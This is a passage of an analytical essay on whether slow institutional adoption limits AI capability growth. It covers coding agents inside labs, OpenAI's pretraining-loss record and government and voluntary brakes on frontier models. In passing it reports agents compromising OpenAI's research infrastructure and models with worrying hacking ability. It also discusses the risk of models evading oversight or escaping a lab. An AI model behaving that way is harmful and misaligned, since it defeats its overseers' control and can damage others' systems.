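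But learning on the job can move faster than adoption by the average institution. It requires enough willing customers in each kind of work, and for many kinds a few thousand might do. It couldn't happen in jobs that no AI is allowed to do, such as treating patients without a doctor. The claim that slow adoption limits capability growth is therefore strongest where law or liability stops even the most willing employers from using AI. Where some employers are eager, learning on the job is a reason to expect capability to grow faster once AI is in use.

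*AI 2027* included this kind of learning from the start. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, Kokotajlo pointed out that the company in the scenario retrains its model weekly, and eventually daily, on increasing amounts of data from real work. He gave an even chance of humanlike learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate, because he expects automated researchers to discover better methods. Patel finds it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Reed doubts that an isolated lab could tell whether a new method worked.

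Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took a position between Patel's and Kokotajlo's in the same discussion. He shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for AI's most dramatic effects, but thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best humans, making up for the difference with far more computing power and data. He added that if learning from each experience takes a lot of computation, even a working method for learning on the job might not lead to superintelligence very quickly.

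## Software work and the labs' use of their own models

Programming has fewer barriers to adopting AI than most professions, and programmers can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Writing software doesn't require a licence, as practising medicine or law does. The work is already text, so a model can read and produce it directly. Automatic tests catch many mistakes within minutes, and teams keep earlier versions of a program, so they can usually undo a bad change. But some damage, such as a leaked password, is permanent, and large companies may take months to approve a coding agent.

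Programmers adopted AI quickly. In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project cited a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to help write code, and a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. Both figures are now well out of date.

Some of these programmers also build AI. A coding agent may help a bank get its software sooner, but at OpenAI it may speed up the arrival of the next model, which may be better at law and medicine as well as at code. Fast adoption in programming alone could then raise AI capabilities across fields, however slowly courts and hospitals adopted AI. But this would require the extra code to speed up research, and the research to produce models that are better at more than programming.

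### More code and slightly more software

The most careful early experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. The tools have changed so much that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

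METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions new data from a repeat of the experiment. Developers who had taken part the first time now needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, which made the comparison less reliable. AI would probably have helped a lot on those tasks, so METR thought the true gain was larger.

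*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review) doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise, so the extra code wasn't simply broken. But the developers had a target to meet, and they could raise their count by splitting one change into two. Some of the changes that were never reverted may also have been unnecessary.

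Demirer, Musolff and Yang also looked at finished software. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). One possible explanation is that much of the work behind a release did not speed up. By Amdahl's law, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by a factor of 1.3, about 64% of that work must have stayed at its old pace. The estimate is crude, because 180% is the top of the range and each release may have become bigger.

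These studies measured different things (time per task, proposed changes and finished products), so their results don't contradict one another. Turning proposed changes into a product requires somebody to decide what to build, review the code, fix security problems and find out whether customers want the result. Downloads also depend on how much time people have for new software, which AI does little to increase.

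By making code easier to produce, coding agents also encourage people to write programs they will use once and throw away. For most companies, that makes the volume of code a poor measure of output. In an AI lab, though, throwaway code can be valuable, because a program written for one experiment is useful if it produces a result, even if no customer ever sees it. The number of releases would therefore understate how much a lab gains from coding agents.

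### Coding agents inside the labs

A lab can let its staff use a new model months before customers get it, but it is hard to measure how much this speeds up the lab's research.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work this out in July 2026 from Anthropic's report that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding and half on other work, and that research needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, she could only double her time on the other work, so she would get twice as much done and have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that extra code can partly replace other work, as when a dozen quick experiments save a week of argument, or that much of the extra code is worth little.

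Kwa concluded that coding agents alone plausibly more than double what an individual researcher at Anthropic gets done. A standard economic formula gives a similar result: if research output is the square root of the product of code and other work, and other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 2.8. This holds only if the additional code is useful. One reply to Kwa suggested that a company might test more product ideas for less money without getting better at finding good ones. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The calculation also concerns individual researchers, who may all be waiting for the same chips.

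Surveying researchers doesn't settle the matter either. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions.

OpenAI published more detailed records in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). At the start of the year, the median member of its research staff made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Until June, the agents together had worked fewer hours than the people, but by mid-August they were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began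 counting in January 2025, though they had much more computing power too.

The models also help with mundane problems. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This drop may be better evidence of a real gain than the amount of code produced, because nobody had set a target for attendance.

In a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

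| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The time an agent saves can grow faster than its success rate. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If a failed attempt is worthless, the average saving is 3*p* − 0.5 hours, where *p* is the chance of success. Raising that chance from 23% to 46% increases the average saving from about 11 minutes per task to about 53, nearly five times as much. That would help explain why the median researcher's use had risen to $2,400 a day by October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

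The success rates are an imperfect measure of progress because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The rates understate progress if researchers assigned harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid requests that usually fail. For its September report, OpenAI used software to classify the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Success rates also varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Both are technical work inside a company full of AI experts, so slow adoption can't explain the difference. The lower figure also shows that agents can do poorly at writing code even when a computer can run and test it.

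OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

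OpenAI describes some interruptions to its internal use of models, all of which it imposed itself. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of concerns about the model's hacking ability. In the reinforcement learning OpenAI analysed, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

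### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

More code and more experiments support this argument only if they lead to better models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's base models predict text they haven't seen, a measure called pretraining loss or log-perplexity.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it gives 90%, the loss is 0.11. The model's overall loss is the average over all *N* tokens in the test, where *p* is the probability it gave to each correct one:

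loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability (the geometric mean) each model gave to the correct token was 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

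In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

This is the most plausible way for AI use in one narrow area to improve general capability. Coding agents could improve a model's knowledge of medicine just by helping researchers train a better predictor of text, because that text covers medicine along with everything else people write about. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques use the intelligence that comes from this kind of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning,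 mathematics and cybersecurity.

However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the record directly shows only that its models became much better at predicting that code. Raschka expects some gains in pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to include. A model trained on more code would probably do better on this test without necessarily being better at medicine.

The measure also leaves out what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

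### Did coding agents make the loss fall faster?

Coding agents probably didn't start the acceleration, given the dates. Loss began to fall faster in February 2026, when by OpenAI's account its typical researcher was using agents only modestly. The agents' working hours didn't overtake the researchers' until June. Most of the work on a model released in February or March must also have happened well before its release. A few keen users may have made important contributions with agents early, but heavy use across the company came after the trend had changed.

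gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas that people had built up in the meantime and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. The pseudonymous author doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

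Part of the sevenfold acceleration could be a delayed gain arriving all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the whole period from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model in 2026, loss fell by an average of only about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate.

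Part of it could also come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz says the record may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which affects a loss averaged per token. The change came with GPT-4o, though, so it can't by itself explain a break in 2026. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

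Computing power is the biggest gap in the record. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computation used in training, which would help to separate better methods from bigger training runs. The separation would still be imperfect, because some methods work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with three times last year's computing power and finds that last year's methods would have needed ten times last year's computing power to match it, so it concludes that its methods have become 3.3 times as efficient. If it had tested the new methods at last year's scale, it might have found them only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks this bias is usually small, but it would make researchers, and any agents helping them, look somewhat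 more productive than they were.

Agents working alone probably didn't cause the fall, given how badly they did on RSI Bench's pretraining tasks. They could still have helped people who knew what to try work faster, particularly in the second half of the year. If a backlog of human research caused the steep fall, the fall should level off once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If agents are doing more and more of the work, the fall should continue even without a similar jump in computing power.

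The evidence from Anthropic is hard to judge for a different reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI has sped up the company's progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers one such interpretation in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The second might also have come from large-scale reinforcement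 learning, which Anthropic benefited from a year later than OpenAI. Agents may still have contributed, but the timing of Anthropic's speedup isn't strong evidence that they did.

If internal use had greatly accelerated progress, broad measures of capability should show it too. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither the ECI nor another index, MCI, breaks from its trend the way OpenAI's loss does. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning. A model could therefore gain capability without a lower loss, as o3 did, or lower its loss without an equally large gain in capability. According to the title of METR's November capability update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), the skills most relevant to AI research are getting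 harder to measure, so the indices might not show a break even if there was one.

### Where the bottlenecks go

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as a model's loss, but that a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and a change that helps one can harm another. He thinks the last 1–3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty of the later stages of training. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that promised to automate model design when he was a doctoral student, never changed his job.

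Lambert's argument makes the loss record weaker support for the forecasters than it looks, because any contribution agents made to it was on the kind of target that suits them best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar unevenness in an earlier speed-up, which coincided with reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. Three of its four measures accelerated. The fourth, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without any tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hadn't focused on work of that kind. So a gain in one kind of programming can fail to extend even to a similar kind.

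Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four working at once, he says, but few people can use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Because the agents are so alike, they also tend to propose similar solutions. OpenAI's figure for August, 3.1 agent-days per human day, is within the range where Lambert expects large gains, so it doesn't yet test his prediction. The median researcher's spending roughly quadrupled over the next two months, so a test may come soon.

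In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Séb Krier writes that when AI has automated 95% of a process such as research, the remaining 5% can limit how fast the whole process goes. That 5% might be taste, creativity or bureaucracy. He allows that AI could find ways around such obstacles, and compares this to the Indian drug makers who invented far cheaper manufacturing processes in the 1990s. But even they needed years of trial and regulatory work before they changed the industry.

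Taken literally, a 5% bottleneck would still let research go up to 20 times faster. Krier's argument is stronger if the bottleneck grows as the easy work disappears. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort, and says computing power may become more important as other constraints ease. The programmers in the earlier studies had already met this kind of bottleneck. They could write changes faster, but people still had to review them and turn them into something worth releasing.

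Neither Lambert nor Krier attributes these limits mainly to slow adoption by hospitals or courts. Judgement and computing power would be scarce inside a lab even if every hospital used AI. But Krier thinks current systems are best at extending existing methods in fields with frequent and clear feedback, and that deployment helps developers improve their models by showing where they fail and providing data. Internal use gives a lab plenty of feedback and data for programming and AI research. It can also produce a better general predictor, which may then learn other work from fewer examples. But it can't supply examples that nobody has recorded, such as the small adjustments an experienced nurse makes to keep a ward running.

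## Which institutional brakes reach frontier labs

OpenAI itself decided on every interruption to its research in July and August 2026. This fits the AI Futures Project's 2025 description of AI labs as lightly regulated and free to use their latest models. Since 2025, however, the US government has forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and California has begun requiring reports on models that companies use only internally.

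Governments can restrict how people in a particular sector use AI, when companies release models, or how companies train models and use them internally. Restrictions on training and internal use matter most to the dispute over capability, because a lab that can't sell its best model can still use it to build a better one.

### Use in a regulated sector

In the US, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat patients, and the maker then needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can independently review the reasons for the advice. The exemption helps explain why clinicians could start consulting AI so quickly.

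The FDA doesn't regulate how labs train AI models. A lab can build a diagnostic model, however capable, without the agency's permission, as long as it doesn't sell the model for diagnosis or test it on patients.

The agency can, however, slow the learning on the job that Patel hopes for. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device may have to apply again. Since the end of 2022, the agency has been able to authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, so the software can improve within agreed limits. A system whose weights changed after every patient would be hard to describe in such a plan. In this case, regulating use also limits capability, but only for skills that an AI must learn from patients.

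### Release of a model

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models as well as particular uses. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company must then test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. It can also order companies to restrict or withdraw a model, but they don't need its permission to release one.

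Since January 2026, California's frontier-model law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report on each new frontier model when they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements, but neither state can veto a release.

In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing. Under the final text, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before even a limited release to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't authorise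 mandatory licensing for the development or release of AI models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power. It sent Anthropic a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking, three days earlier. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release.

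The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the department could require a licence for it. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, also calls the controls unprecedented. Anthropic cut off everyone because, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

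The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen the method used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier model releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government never published its evidence.

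On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

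Conner (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government doesn't approve companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But the same report says the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. Lutnick also wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

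Conner's description fits well, because a company that refuses a voluntary review now knows that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement overnight. The system lacks the predictability of ordinary licensing. An applicant for a drug licence knows what evidence the FDA wants and roughly how long the decision will take. The administration hasn't published its framework for AI, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. If the Miami Herald's source is right, the government's approval of Fable 5 protected the model for only three days.

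The forecasters' description of labs as lightly regulated is therefore out of date for releases. But the delays so far have lasted weeks, compared with years of trials for a new drug.

### Training and internal use

For up to 18 days, the June directive also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's two newest models, even for research. The forecasters had said this kind of obstacle to internal use didn't exist. But the directive didn't stop Anthropic from training new models or its American employees from using the existing ones.

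The EU's AI Act mostly doesn't cover work inside a lab. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company may still have to notify the European Commission during training, because the deadline is two weeks after it knows that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. One recital (an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law) says the rules for models shouldn't apply to purely internal use that isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. The next sentence says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant rules. Lawyers could argue over how these sentences fit together, but the duties apply to companies that put models on the European market, so they probably don't cover a model that a Californian company uses only internally.

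California's law goes further than the European one on internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. New York follows California closely on this point. But the companies assess their own risks, and they can change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons. The state can't stop a training run under the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tiny sum compared with what the leading labs spend on computing power.

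Liability for negligence applies to a lab's internal work as well as its products. If a model escaped from a careless company and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue. That gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts usually act after the harm. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting new rules to add to this liability without weakening it.

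The proposals in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would fill much of the gap. Congress would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly an employee's access. The government could block internal training and use as well as releases, under a defined administrative process. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports that power but doubts that any process could prevent disputed judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is so undeveloped. None of these proposals is law yet. The only government limits that directly reduce training capacity are those on advanced chips, and they target China.

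### Anthropic's voluntary delays

In the same essay, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

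Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. The estimate uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. That assumption explains most of the result, because the researchers still have their chips and existing models, and can start the training run in January with any better methods they have found by then. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

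It may also miss a more important change. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Moving them reduces capabilities research, whereas the delay only postpones one training run.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay could halve its lead, even though the world gets dangerous capabilities only a few days later. If the rival is already level with Anthropic and doesn't slow down, the delay may not postpone them at all. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies say that each company is under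 intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research everywhere.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, to keep AI from building its own successors faster than people can follow.

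A waiting period delays a lab by less than the length of the wait, because the lab can keep working with its previous model. Suppose a lab would need 120 days to develop its next model with its previous model, and its newest model doubles the speed of research. If the lab could use the newest model immediately, it would need 60 days. With a 60-day wait, it does half of the work with the previous model in those 60 days and the other half with the newest model in 30, so it needs 90 days, 30 more than without the wait.

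If research goes *r* times faster with the newest model, waiting *W* days to use it delays research by *W*(1 − 1/*r*) days per generation of models, as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations will follow once self-improvement takes off. If each doubled the speed of research, six 14-day waits would delay research by 42 days in total.

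The forecasters' model is more complicated and applies the waiting period to every small improvement, but its results are of the same order of magnitude. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those in Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which uses the same group's latest model. All the estimates assume that the waiting period stays in force while AI takes over AI research.

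| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had earlier hoped pacing might gain. Häggström is harsher about Anthropic's 14 days, comparing them to a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop.

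These figures depend on the forecasters' belief that new models will greatly speed up research. If a new model made research only 10% faster, a 14-day wait would delay each generation by little more than a day. A waiting period therefore slows progress least when self-improvement is weak and least dangerous, so it is a sensible precaution for people who disagree about how strong self-improvement will be. The forecasters would still prefer a cap on the computing power companies can use for AI research, because it would also limit what a lab can do with its older models.

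### Models that stay inside the labs

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A week earlier, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

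A brake that delays only release widens the gap between a lab's best model and the one the public can use. Suppose a lab's best model improves by one point a month on some scale, and customers get each model two months after the lab does. The public is then two points behind the lab. If safety reviews lengthen the wait to six months, the gap grows to six points, even though the lab is improving as fast as before. If the lab then uses its unreleased models to double its pace, the gap grows to twelve. While the wait is getting longer, people outside the lab see progress stall, even though progress inside may be speeding up.

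If slow adoption limits how fast capabilities grow, a long pause on releases should also slow a lab's progress, so such a pause would be a good test of the claim. The pauses so far have been too short to test this, and labs still learn from the hundreds of millions of people who use their older models.

Narayanan and Kapoor tie both benefits and risks to deployment, so the gap itself matters little to them. A model that no hospital can use won't change how nurses work or cause a patient to get the wrong drug. They also expect governments to add restrictions when new dangers appear. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new limits on trading, including circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically.

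This reply is strong for hospitals, courts and most other workplaces, and it supports the claim that AI's impact will be slow. It is weaker for dangers that don't depend on a release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, which is one reason Anthropic gave for its delay. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Flash Crash is a reassuring precedent only for accidents that a society can recover from, because the new limits came after the crash.

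Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a lab that uses thousands of agents for its own research has deployed them, so governments should regulate that use like any other. They already agree with the forecasters that governments should watch for hidden self-improvement inside companies. But the main American law that currently requires reporting on this is California's, and the companies write the reports themselves.

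## Military demand and rivalry between great powers

A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to waive precautions it would otherwise insist on. Much of the scenario in *AI 2027* depends on this motive. In it, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and China's leading AI company later trails by only about two months. When OpenBrain researchers find signs that their newest model is misaligned, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the model because its members fear that China would overtake them during a pause.

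If real governments think the same way, caution in hospitals and courts hardly matters, because a frightened state can exempt its armed forces and its best labs from the rules that slow everyone else. Some American officials already talk like this. The Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

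Rivalry could speed up armies' use of AI, labs' development of better models, or both, but evidence that it speeds up one is often poor evidence that it speeds up the other.

### Races between companies and between countries

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that they think need deeper analysis. They worry less about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy applications without enough oversight.

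Races of that kind have a long history. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines cut corners on safety because workers and customers bore most of the cost of accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a race ends once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. They conclude that AI races will be sector-specific and that regulators can deal with them one sector at a time.

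Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, had a worse safety record and lost its permits. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers, and when the essay came out the company faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause success here. Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had Google's money. But the mechanism is plausible, because a crash is visible, people can usually tell whose car was involved, and a regulator can revoke a permit.

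They acknowledge that social media went differently. Competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms do, and regulators were slow to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no obvious reason for countries to race to adopt AI carelessly, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. A health service that rushes out a bad diagnostic tool, for example, harms its own patients. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI adoption to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. In 2025 they saw plenty of talk about racing China to develop models, but no matching rush to use AI carelessly.

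This is a good answer to the fear that hospitals will drop their standards to keep up with Chinese hospitals. It doesn't answer the forecasters, who fear a race to develop models and harm that would spread beyond one country. The nuclear comparison also works less well for AI because the Pentagon uses versions of the same commercial models as everyone else, so a state that wants a military advantage has a reason to hurry civilian labs. Leaving out military AI keeps the essay's subject manageable, but it also leaves out one of the main ways governments might come to override the limits the essay describes.

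### How new technology becomes national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as governments in a technology race think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the advantage goes to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy, whereas many accounts of rising powers emphasize dominance of the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many American industries, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan later led in memory chips and consumer electronics but didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread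 through more of the economy.

Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the same idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They found that electricity changed warfare broadly but slowly, partly by making the industries that supported armies more productive. They expect AI to change warfare in a similar way.

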